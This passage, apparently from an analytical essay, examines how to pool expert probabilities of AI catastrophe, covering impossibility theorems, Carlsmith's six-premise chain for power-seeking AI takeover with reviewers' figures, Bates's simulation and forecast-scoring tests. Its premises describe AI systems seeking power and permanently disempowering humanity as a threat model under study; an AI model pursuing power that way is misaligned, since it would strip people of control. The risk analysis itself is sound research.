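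This exemption disappears once the planner divides catastrophe by threat model. With three or more outcomes, such as "power-seeking takeover", "gradual disempowerment" and "no catastrophe", any rule other than a weighted average must violate event-by-event pooling or zero preservation. This is why geometric pooling turned an agreed 20.1% into 3.4% in the earlier two-route example. An office that only wants one total could keep the yes/no question, but it will probably want the breakdown as well, because different routes call for different precautions.

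Giving up zero preservation doesn't help much. Genest (1984) shows in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property* that marginalization alone still requires a weighted sum, although the sum can include a fixed probability distribution that doesn't come from any expert. For example, a planner could give two experts a weight of 0.4 each and the remaining 0.2 to a fixed estimate of 5%. Reports of 10% and 0.1% would then give 5.04%. Two reports of zero would give 1%, which may suit a planner who doubts that anyone can rule out catastrophe. Genest's formula also allows some negative weights, and the pooled risk falls when an expert with a negative weight raises their estimate.

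### Adding the requirement to update

In 1984 Genest also showed that a pooling rule satisfying both marginalization and external Bayesianity must ignore all but one of the experts. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) reach the same conclusion from what they call conditionalization, a weaker requirement than external Bayesianity. Conditionalization covers only evidence that rules some outcomes out with certainty, whereas external Bayesianity also covers evidence that makes outcomes more or less likely.

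Their argument begins by showing that conditionalization implies zero preservation. If every expert already gives A zero, learning that A is false changes nobody's probabilities, so the pool can't change either. It would have to change if it had given A any probability. Event-by-event pooling then forces a weighted average, by the theorem above. For a weighted average to satisfy conditionalization, the following must hold for any A and B:

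w₁P₁(B | A)P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(B | A)Pₙ(A) = [w₁P₁(B | A) + … + wₙPₙ(B | A)] × P(A)

The left side is the pooled probability that both happen. The right side is the pooled probability of B after everyone learns A, multiplied by the pooled probability of A. If the first expert's P₁(B | A) rises by d and nothing else changes, the left side rises by w₁ × d × P₁(A) and the right side by w₁ × d × P(A). So if the first expert has any weight, the two sides can stay equal only if P₁(A) equals the pooled P(A), whatever the other experts report. That is guaranteed only if the first expert is a dictator, whose probability is always the pooled probability.

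Russell and colleagues describe a company board that averages its members' probabilities and, as a result, accepts bets that together are certain to lose money. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, while the other half reverses these figures. Everyone considers the two factories independent. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of that at 5/9, so the board accepts. The anvil factory then fails, and the stockbroker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The average probability of that is 1/2, so the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000, and exactly one of the two bets will pay out, so it loses $1,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, a second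 bet on the balloon factory's success, at the same price and payout, would have led to the same loss.

The theorem assumes that the pool depends only on the experts' current probabilities. Raiffa's method of reweighting a linear pool avoids the conflict by dropping this assumption. Under his method, two panels with identical current probabilities can have different pools if their members have different track records. Of the ways to avoid the conflict, this one probably gives up the least when exactly one model is right.

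### Two premises and a 41% conjunction

Suppose a catastrophe requires both that AI systems develop misaligned goals and that people fail to contain them. One expert gives each premise 90%, the other gives each 10%, and both treat the premises as independent. The first expert puts the probability of both premises at 81%, and the second puts it at 1%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 50% for each premise and 41% for both. If the premises were independent in the pool, the probability of both would be 25%.

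For two experts with weights w and 1 − w, who give the premises X and Y the probabilities x₁, y₁ and x₂, y₂, the discrepancy is

P(X and Y) − P(X)P(Y) = w(1 − w)(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂)

In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. It is zero only if one expert has all the weight, if they agree about X, or if they agree about Y. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to Laddaga (1977) and Lehrer and Wagner (1983). Russell and colleagues report that Lehrer and Wagner showed that event-by-event pooling generally cannot preserve independence when there are at least five outcomes. Genest's paper on marginalization identifies the exceptions, which are copying one expert and always returning the same distribution of zeros and ones.

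Geometric pooling does give 25% here. There are four outcomes: both premises hold, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The first expert gives them 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, and the second gives them 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The geometric mean for every outcome is 9%, so each gets 25% after rescaling to make the total 100%.

Adding a fifth outcome can undo this. Suppose the planner splits "both premises hold" into a fast and a slow catastrophe. The first expert splits the 81% into 80% and 1%, and the second splits the 1% into 0.1% and 0.9%. Neither has changed their mind about the premises, but geometric pooling now gives about 42% for each premise and 12% for both, whereas independence would require 17%. Dietrich and List note that Genest and Wagner extended the negative result in 1987 to a much wider class of rules, so the failure affects linear, geometric and multiplicative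 pooling.

It isn't clear that a planner should mind. If exactly one of the two experts has the right model, learning that the first premise is true makes the first expert's model more likely to be the right one, which raises the probability of the second premise from 50% to 82%. The premises are independent within each model but not for someone who doesn't know which model is right, so in this case 41% is the correct probability that both are true.

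Agreement about independence can also be accidental. Russell and colleagues cite an example of Wagner's in which one person thinks a die is fair, which makes rolling an even number independent of rolling a multiple of three. Another thinks the die is loaded, but in a way that happens to leave the two events independent. Nothing of value seems to be lost if the pool makes them dependent. Dietrich and List suggest preserving independence only where it reflects how the events are causally connected.

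Elkin and Pettigrew take the failure more seriously. They cite an argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli that a group that violates the requirement will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. But the probabilities in a linear pool are coherent, so no set of bets priced at those probabilities can guarantee a loss. The group would face a guaranteed loss only if it also priced some bets as though the premises were still independent.

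### Treating two experts alike

A planner who wants a fixed rule that updates consistently has to give up event-by-event pooling, but Russell and colleagues prove that giving it up isn't enough. With at least two experts and three outcomes, no rule satisfies conditionalization, unanimity on each event, anonymity and neutrality together. Anonymity means that swapping the experts' reports doesn't change the result. Neutrality means that if every expert's probabilities for two outcomes are swapped, the pooled probabilities are swapped too.

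Their proof uses the numbers in this table, with labels for the outcomes added here.

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Expert 2 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Pool | 5/14 | 5/14 | 4/14 |

Unanimity fixes the pooled probability of "no catastrophe" at 2/7, or 4/14. The experts' probabilities for the two routes to catastrophe are swapped, so anonymity and neutrality require the pool to give each route 5/14. Suppose everyone then learns that there will be no takeover. Expert 1 moves to 2/3 for gradual disempowerment and 1/3 for no catastrophe, and Expert 2 moves to 1/3 and 2/3. These probabilities are also swapped, so pooling them must give 1/2 to each outcome. But updating the original pool gives 5/9 to gradual disempowerment and 4/9 to no catastrophe.

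A planner could have reasons to treat takeover differently from gradual disempowerment, and so might reject neutrality. In their second theorem, Russell and colleagues drop that assumption and still derive a contradiction for groups of two. The argument extends to any even number of people, such as the 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study.

Conditionalization implies that the pooled ratio between two outcomes depends only on the experts' own ratios. Russell and colleagues compare cases in which the experts agree about one of the outcomes to show that the pooled ratio must be the ordinary average of the experts' ratios, provided these are at least one. Suppose one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and the other gives them 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. One expert considers the second outcome as likely as the first, and the other considers it three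 times as likely, so the pooled ratio must be two. One considers the third outcome three times as likely as the second, and the other considers them equally likely, so that pooled ratio must also be two. The pool must therefore make the third outcome four times as likely as the first. But both experts consider it three times as likely, so averaging their ratios gives three, which contradicts the previous result.

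Any fixed rule that treats two experts alike and satisfies conditionalization will sometimes contradict a probability on which both agree, so the fall from 20.1% to 3.4% is not just a quirk of geometric pooling. Such a contradiction can be useful. Under geometric pooling, the company board's probability that exactly one factory will succeed is 1/2, although every member puts it at 5/9. The board therefore declines the first bet and avoids the certain loss.

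Some useless rules satisfy anonymity and conditionalization. A planner could choose a prior in advance, rule out whatever the experts all consider impossible, and ignore everything else they say. The answer would be the same whether they reported 10% or 0.1%. Russell and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring continuity, which means that a tiny change in the reports never makes the pooled probability jump. They prove that the only rules that satisfy conditionalization, continuity and neutrality are weighted geometric ones, although the weights needn't add up to one.

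### Six kinds of evidence a group might receive

Russell and colleagues consider evidence that reaches every expert and rules out outcomes on the planner's list. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, points out that evidence may reach only some experts. Evidence may also concern something that isn't on the list, such as a test result when the list contains only kinds of catastrophe. Such evidence changes the probabilities of the listed outcomes without necessarily ruling any out. These distinctions produce six versions of the requirement that a group update by Bayes' rule.

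| | Everyone learns it | Only one expert learns it | Any number may learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that rules out listed outcomes | Geometric, at least one weight above zero | Geometric, all weights above zero | Geometric, all weights above zero |
| Evidence about something not on the list | Geometric, weights add up to one | Multiplicative, every weight is one | No rule |

Here "geometric" includes rules whose weights don't add up to one. The results assume at least three outcomes, at least one of which every expert considers possible. Most also assume that the pool changes continuously with the reports. Except where no rule exists, the results require that if every expert considers all the outcomes equally likely, the pool gives them equal probabilities. If the rule must also handle cases where no outcome seems possible to every expert, the only rules left depend on a single expert,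 and for four of the six versions there are none.

The conflict in the second row is easy to see for geometric rules. When evidence reaches every expert, the pool updates correctly only if the weights add up to one, as in the earlier proof. When evidence with likelihood L reaches only one expert, it changes the pool by L raised to that expert's weight. That expert could be any of them, so every weight must be one. With two experts, the weights would have to add up to both one and two. Dietrich proves that no other kind of rule can avoid the conflict.

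Most evidence about AI belongs in the second row. A test in which a model copies itself may raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, but it doesn't settle whether one will happen. Published results reach almost everyone in the field, while a researcher's experience inside a company may reach only a few colleagues. The AI debate therefore best fits the cell with no pooling rule.

The impossibility arises because the group has no probabilities for the evidence itself, so Dietrich doesn't conclude that groups can never be fully Bayesian. If the list of outcomes included every possible finding, the first row would apply and geometric rules would work. But with three kinds of outcome and ten yes/no findings, each expert would have to give probabilities for 3,072 combinations.

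### Whether a group must reason like one person

All these results about updating assume that pooled probabilities should behave like the beliefs of a single reasoner. A defender of Lindley's supra-Bayesian approach can reply that they need not. On this view, coherence is a standard for a person who has beliefs and makes decisions, and the only such person here is the planner. The experts are sources of evidence, like thermometers, and need not update as a group by Bayes' rule.

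Dietrich observes that supra-Bayesian pooling violates all six versions of the demand, and argues that it yields the planner's beliefs rather than the group's. This is hardly a fault for a government office deciding how to prepare, since the office will act on the number. But an office that averages the experts' figures every year and acts on the results can't use this defense, because it is in the same position as the company board. It can avoid the board's mistake by updating its own probabilities, but then it needs a prior and likelihoods, which a fixed formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

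Others reject marginalization. Dietrich and List find it implausible for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", because people's views about snow and about wind both seem relevant. "Catastrophe by any route" is also a combination, so a planner might reasonably consider the experts' views on each route. The earlier card game supports this, because pooling event by event means ignoring the players' probabilities for the individual deals, which determined who would win.

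Dietrich and List note that marginalization lets a committee handle one question at a time and prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the answer to one question by adding others. This protection matters for AI risk because a geometric pool can change a lot when someone divides the same futures differently.

One compromise is to require event-by-event pooling only for basic questions and derive the rest from the answers. Dietrich and List (2013) develop this idea in a companion paper and show that some sets of questions without "and" or "or" combinations allow rules other than averaging probabilities. For instance, a planner could ask about takeover and misuse separately, as events that might both happen, and average the log-odds for each. But the chance of at least one catastrophe also depends on how the routes are related, and asking the experts for that chance adds an "or" question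 to the list.

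## Pooling premise by premise or pooling the totals

When experts estimate the risk of catastrophe step by step, a planner can pool their final probabilities, or pool their probabilities for each step and multiply the results. The two methods can give very different answers even with the same pooling rule. They can be compared using Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, because a public table lists his probabilities for six premises alongside those of twelve reviewers.

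These are historical data. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021. Carlsmith raised this to more than 10% in May 2022, without giving new figures for the premises. Some reviewers gave low totals partly because they doubted that the necessary AI would exist by 2070, and they might answer differently today.

### Six premises and thirteen people

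Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the premises short labels. In Carlsmith's version, each is a claim about what will happen by 2070:

1. **Possibility:** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what they could do with power.
2. **Incentives:** People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
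3. **Alignment difficulty:** It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **Power-seeking:** Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. **Disempowerment:** This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe:** The loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

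Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the six gives the probability of the whole chain. The last column of the table shows this product for the ten people who answered every question.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
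| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 43.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30.0% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9.0% |
| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | >77% | – |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
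| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | – |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | well below 1% | <0.1% | <0.001% | – |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5.1% |

The probabilities in Tarsney's row, for example, multiply to 0.55 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.0352, or log-odds of −3.31. Soares used a shorter chain, giving 95% to each of two broader premises after the first. A stated total can differ from the product of the premises. Kokotajlo's total is much higher than the product, and Kokotajlo objected to the report, among other things, because multiplying many stages can mislead.

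### Pooling the thirteen totals

If we take Soares's "more than 77%" as 77% and the second anonymous reviewer's "less than 0.001%" as 0.001%, all thirteen stated totals together have a mean of 15.9%, a median of 3.5% and a geometric pool of 1.4%. The next table shows how much these results depend on a few people's estimates.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen | 15.9% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
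| Without Soares | 10.8% | 2.75% | 0.9% |
| Without Thorstad | 17.2% | 4.25% | 3.5% |
| Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | 18.8% | 5% | 7.2% |

Leaving out Soares's estimate cuts the mean by about a third, and leaving out Thorstad's more than doubles the geometric pool. Leaving out the two lowest estimates raises the geometric pool fivefold, though according to the table of reviews, one of those two people may have misread a premise. Replacing Carlsmith's original 5% with his later 10% has a much smaller effect, moving the mean to 16.3% and the geometric pool to 1.5%.

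The geometric pool depends heavily on Thorstad's estimate, which is so low mainly because Thorstad assigns 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. Together, these divide the total by 200,000. Thorstad argues that the usual case for these premises confuses the claim that power would help an agent achieve many different goals with the claim that the agent would pursue power whatever the consequences. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems that care so little about these other things that they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad grants that training may produce somewhat misaligned goals, but finds no good argument that the misalignment will be this extreme.

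This is a serious objection to the power-seeking account, but it doesn't establish a probability as low as 0.1%. Showing that the leading arguments for a claim fail removes a reason to believe it, but getting down to 0.1% requires either evidence against the claim or a low starting probability. Part of Thorstad's evidence is that GPT-4o refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up cancer research, but what a chatbot says in a conversation is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would act. Averaging the log-odds nonetheless counts Thorstad's estimate as very strong evidence against catastrophe.

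### Averaging the totals or the premises

The rest of the comparison uses the ten people who gave all six probabilities. Each person's total is the product of their six probabilities. Averaging these totals gives 10.6%. Averaging the ten answers to each premise and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%.

The cause is that people who give a high probability to one premise tend to give high probabilities to the others. Multiplying the averages ignores this correlation, as in the earlier example with two premises, and the effect can be much larger with six. If one person gives 10% to each of the six premises and another gives 99%, the average of their totals is 47%, but averaging each premise first and then multiplying gives 2.6%.

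Among the ten, Kokotajlo and Lifland give at least 65% to every premise, and their two products make up 70% of the sum of all ten. The correlation between premises is far from perfect. For example, the first anonymous reviewer gives 90% to disempowerment but only 10% to the premise before it. Still, the correlation is strong enough to make the average of the ten products almost twice the product of the average premise probabilities.

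The next table shows where the gap arises. The middle column gives the average of the ten people's answers for each premise. The last column gives the probability of each premise, given the earlier ones, implied by averaging their whole chains.

| Premise | Average of the answers | Implied by averaging whole chains |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Incentives | 68.5% | 65.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 51.0% | 58.8% |
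| Power-seeking | 58.3% | 66.0% |
| Disempowerment | 52.0% | 70.8% |
| Catastrophe | 84.9% | 94.0% |
| All six | 5.6% | 10.6% |

The difference is largest for disempowerment. Its probability is conditional on the first four premises coming true, which some of the ten expected far more than others. Averaging whole chains gives more weight to those who expected it, as the earlier reweighting formula does. By that point Kokotajlo's weight has risen from 10% to 29% and Lifland's to 25%, while Thorstad's has fallen to 0.003%. Averaging the premises separately gives Thorstad's 0.5% a tenth of the weight, even though Thorstad thought the first four premises would almost certainly not all come true.

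10.6% is the better summary if each person's six answers come from a single view of how AI will develop and the planner doesn't know whose view is right. Carlsmith has pointed out that the difficulty of alignment, the date when powerful AI arrives and the quality of society's response are largely separate matters. But the planner's estimates of them should still be linked if the same people are likely to be right about all three.

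Pooling the premises separately makes more sense when the answers reflect different kinds of expertise. A planner might trust an economist more about incentives and a machine-learning researcher more about alignment, and weight their answers accordingly. This method can also use Wallace's five answers, which pooling the totals leaves out because they don't form a complete chain. And some of the correlation may come from a general optimism or pessimism that affects every answer. A planner might want to remove that part, but can't tell from the ten rows of figures how large it is.

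### Three geometric answers from the same ten people

Geometric pooling of the ten totals gives 1.5%. If the planner averages the log-odds for each premise and then multiplies, the answer is 4.7%. There is also a third way, because each chain has seven possible endings: it can fail at any of the six premises, or all six can be true. Tarsney's answers give these probabilities:

| First premise to fail | Probability |
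|---|---|
| Possibility | 45% |
| Incentives | 11% |
| Alignment difficulty | 22% |
| Power-seeking | 13.2% |
| Disempowerment | 4.4% |
| Catastrophe | 0.88% |
| None | 3.52% |

Pooling all ten people's probabilities for the seven endings gives 2.0% for the last one.

All three calculations start from 1.38%, the geometric mean of the ten people's totals. The planner gets the same number by taking the geometric mean for each premise and multiplying the results. The answers differ only because of the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one.

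- **Totals:** The geometric means for catastrophe and no catastrophe are 1.38% and 88.1%, which add up to 89.5%. Dividing 1.38% by this sum gives 1.5%.
- **Seven endings:** The geometric means add up to only 70.1%, because people also disagree about how a safe outcome would come about. Dividing by 70.1% gives 2.0%.
- **Each premise:** The planner rescales six times, once for every premise. The six sums range from 67.8% for disempowerment to 91.6% for catastrophe, and multiplying them gives 29.5%. Dividing by 29.5% gives 4.7%.

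Using seven endings raises the result because, as explained earlier, geometric pooling favours catastrophe when the planner splits up the safe outcome. Pooling by premise raises it further because it fully rescales the answers to each premise, even where most people think an earlier premise will have failed.

Linear pooling therefore gives a lower probability of catastrophe when applied premise by premise than when applied to the totals, and geometric pooling gives a higher one. Leaving out Thorstad widens the gap for geometric pooling.

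| Method | All ten | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, totals | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Linear, by premise | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Geometric, totals | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| Geometric, seven endings | 2.0% | 6.1% |
| Geometric, by premise | 4.7% | 9.6% |

Without Thorstad, pooling by premise gives a higher result with the geometric rule than with the linear one, because most of the remaining answers are above 50%, where the log-odds scale gives extra influence to answers close to 100%. So "the geometric pool of the reviewers" could mean anything from 1.5% to 4.7% for the same ten people, and the linear pool could be 5.6% or 10.6%.

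### Mixing different people's premises

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses the premise-by-premise approach and reaches a much lower figure. It draws on a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions adapted Carlsmith's chain by assuming that someone invents human-level AI, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.

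A simulation then picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six premises, and multiplied the six answers. Averaging the log-odds of 5,000 such results gave 1.6%, while averaging the probabilities gave 9.6%. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to argue that we shouldn't be surprised to see no alien civilisations.

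Bates explains that many results are low because a single low answer can sharply reduce the product, and no high answer can raise it again. Four premises at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a final premise at 100% would leave that total unchanged. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people overestimate the risk because they ignore how uncertain each premise is.

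The essay attributes the gap between 1.6% and the 18.7% that comes from multiplying the survey's average answers to this uncertainty, but the gap comes from how the numbers are averaged. When a simulation draws each premise independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart from sampling noise. If the six survey figures had been ordinary averages, the simulated chains would also have averaged about 18.7%. A reader of the essay noticed that the figures were averages of the log-odds, which are higher than ordinary averages here because most answers are well above 50%. Using ordinary averages for the premises lowers the result from 18.7% to 9.6%, and averaging the log-odds of the simulated totals lowers it to 1.6%.

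Several readers objected to the second step. If the simulated chains represent worlds we might live in, the overall risk has to be the ordinary average of their risks. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points by themselves, which is more than 1.6%. One reader compared this to a gamble whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so a bet that gains $80 or loses $20 makes $5 on average. Averaging the log-odds gives a 9% chance of winning, and anyone who relied on that figure would turn the bet down.

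Bates thinks the spread matters more than the choice of average. Bates argues that low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different policies, which a single figure obscures, so funders should spend more on finding out which one we live in. Similarly, a homeowner told that the local risk of fire is 10% a year would want to know whether their house is well wired, with a 1% risk, or badly wired, with a 50% risk. This is good advice when the spread reflects facts that somebody could check, but the survey's spread reflects disagreement among 42 people. Many of the simulated worlds also combine answers that no single respondent would accept together.

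That mixing also lowers the results. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Multiplying each respondent's own six answers instead raises the ordinary average from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the average of the log-odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates regards an error of this size as tolerable when opinions differ by orders of magnitude, but mixing the answers still removes almost half of the average risk. The same would happen with Carlsmith's reviewers. The average is 10.6% when each person's answers are kept together, and 5.6% over every possible combination of the ten people's answers.

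### Chains that favour a low answer

All these figures use a chain in which every premise must be true for catastrophe to happen. Nate Soares, one of the reviewers, argues that this structure pushes estimates down because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. If they give each premise about 50%, the total will be about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the format largely explains it. People may also fail to raise their later probabilities enough once they assume the earlier premises. If the first few steps of a detailed prediction come true, whoever made it probably understood something, which makes the later steps more likely.

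*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* acknowledges both problems, and also that catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, which makes the product a lower bound. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the appendix, Carlsmith uses a shorter chain, with 65% for possibility, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for catastrophe, which again gives about 5%. Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so comparing them is not a strong test of whether the number of premises matters. Soares's quick estimates were 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Still, the number of premises seems to explain little of the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares accepts that a gap this large also reflects significant disagreement about AI itself, such as how hard alignment is and whether society would respond well to early disasters.

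Soares's other complaint is harder to answer. Carlsmith also restated the argument as a list of ways things could go well, but any one of them was enough for survival. Soares would compare the chain for catastrophe with a chain for survival, in which several things must all go right. Someone who gave three such requirements 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at only 22.5%. In this example, which does not use Soares's own numbers, cautious-looking answers lead to a high risk because survival requires every step.

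Eli Lifland, another reviewer, makes a similar point by comparing the problem to a board game. A player usually thinks about how to reach a winning position, which for AI would be a stable state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. The chain makes it easy to focus on whether a particular system will cause disaster and forget how many developers would all have to avoid causing one. Lifland's six answers give 30%, and Lifland puts the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

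Carlsmith replied to Lifland that the chance of reaching a good future depends on much else, including misuse and dangers unrelated to AI. He replied to Soares that multiplying is appropriate when a prediction really does require several things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A chain for survival also needs a justification for treating every step as necessary, since humanity might survive a short timeline or a poor research effort if alignment turns out to be easy. These replies are fair, but the same test applies to the chain for catastrophe. Its premises about strong incentives and difficult alignment aren't strictly necessary either, because someone could build a dangerous system out of curiosity or mishandle an easy problem.

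The direction of the chain matters most when a planner pools by premise. In the earlier example, one person gave 10% to each of six steps towards catastrophe and the other gave 99%. Averaging each step put the risk at 2.6%, and averaging the totals put it at 47%. If the six steps instead lead to survival and the two people give the same answers, averaging each step puts survival at 2.6% and the risk at 97.4%, whereas averaging the totals puts the risk at 53%. Pooling the totals avoids most of this effect, but it can't correct a bias that the chain has introduced into each person's estimate.

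## Which rule forecasts more accurately

Another way to choose a pooling rule is to apply several rules to old forecasts and see which would have been most accurate. In the larger tests on human forecasters, geometric pooling has beaten the plain average, though most of its lead disappears when researchers also correct the average for excessive caution. These tests use questions very different from the one about AI catastrophe.

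### Two ways to score a probability

Counting correct guesses is too crude a way to compare pooling rules. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 80%, the mean is 55%, the geometric pool is 57% and the multiplicative pool is 63%. As Tammet and colleagues point out, such rules can all lead to the same yes/no decision, so counting correct decisions doesn't show which rule is more accurate. Researchers therefore use scores that depend on the probability itself.

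Lower Brier and logarithmic scores mean more accurate forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
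|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Someone who believes q and reports p expects a Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

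which is smallest when p equals q.

The two scores differ most for extreme forecasts. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% instead of 1% loses an extra 0.018 under the Brier score and an extra 2.3 under the logarithmic score. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden treat the choice between the scores as a value judgement about how different such probabilities are.

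### A pooling rule for each score

Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that each proper scoring rule has a matching pooling rule. Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and a planner who knows nothing about the subject has to give a forecast. The planner could pick an expert at random and repeat that expert's forecast. The matching pooling rule gives the largest improvement over this strategy that the planner can guarantee whatever happens.

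| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, random expert (expected) | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Brier, mean of 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic, random expert (expected) | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| Logarithmic, geometric pool of 25% | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Under the Brier score, the mean gains 0.04 whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 31% would gain more if the event happened but less if it didn't, so its guaranteed gain would be smaller. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric pool gains about 0.11 in either case, and again no other forecast guarantees as much.

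The gain is the same for both outcomes only if the difference between the planner's two possible scores equals the experts' average difference. For a forecast p, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p under the Brier score, so the planner has to average the probabilities. Under the logarithmic score it is −ln p + ln(1 − p), which is minus the log-odds, so the planner has to average the log-odds.

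It is easy to score better than a randomly chosen expert, so a rule guaranteed to do so may not be the most accurate in practice. Neyman expects geometric pooling to do better under either the Brier or the logarithmic score, and doesn't conclude that people should average probabilities whenever they use the Brier score. Neyman advises using the same considerations to choose both the score and the pooling rule. A planner who thinks 1% and 0.01% are both effectively zero can use the Brier score and the mean, while one who thinks the difference matters has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score and the geometric pool.

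### Tests on resolved questions

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tests a rule that averages the log-odds of the forecasts and multiplies the result by a factor estimated from the data. On forecasts from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events, the rule was more accurate than several widely used ones. According to Jaime Sevilla's summary of the results, averaging the log-odds without the extra factor also beat both the mean and the median.

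In an earlier experiment, in 1978, Seaver asked 11 groups of four people 100 trivia questions, and the mean and the geometric pool did about equally well. Sevilla notes that the individual probabilities all lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules give similar answers.

In 2021, one of Sevilla's readers compared the rules on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. With equal weights, the Brier score was 0.130 for geometric pooling, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. In the same order, the logarithmic scores were 0.409, 0.417 and 0.438. Giving more weight to recent forecasts made a bigger difference than changing the rule. It improved the mean's Brier score to 0.122, better than equal-weight geometric pooling.

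More recent results are mixed. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares the mean and the median of the first thirty forecasts on each question in a series of forecasting tournaments. The median generally did better, probably because outlying forecasts affect it less. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compares a large set of rules on three datasets. Most were similar in accuracy, but the majority beat both the simple average and the median. Many of these rules gave more weight to people who showed signs of good judgement, such as giving better reasons or being willing to change their minds.

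Linear pooling did better in a test on AI forecasters. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. They divided the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and measured how often two weaker models together matched the best model in their group on the Brier score. With equal weights, linear pooling did so for 6.2% of 1,121 pairs and geometric pooling for 4.6%. With weights learned from half of the data, linear pooling did so for 28.1% of pairs and log-odds pooling for 7.5%.

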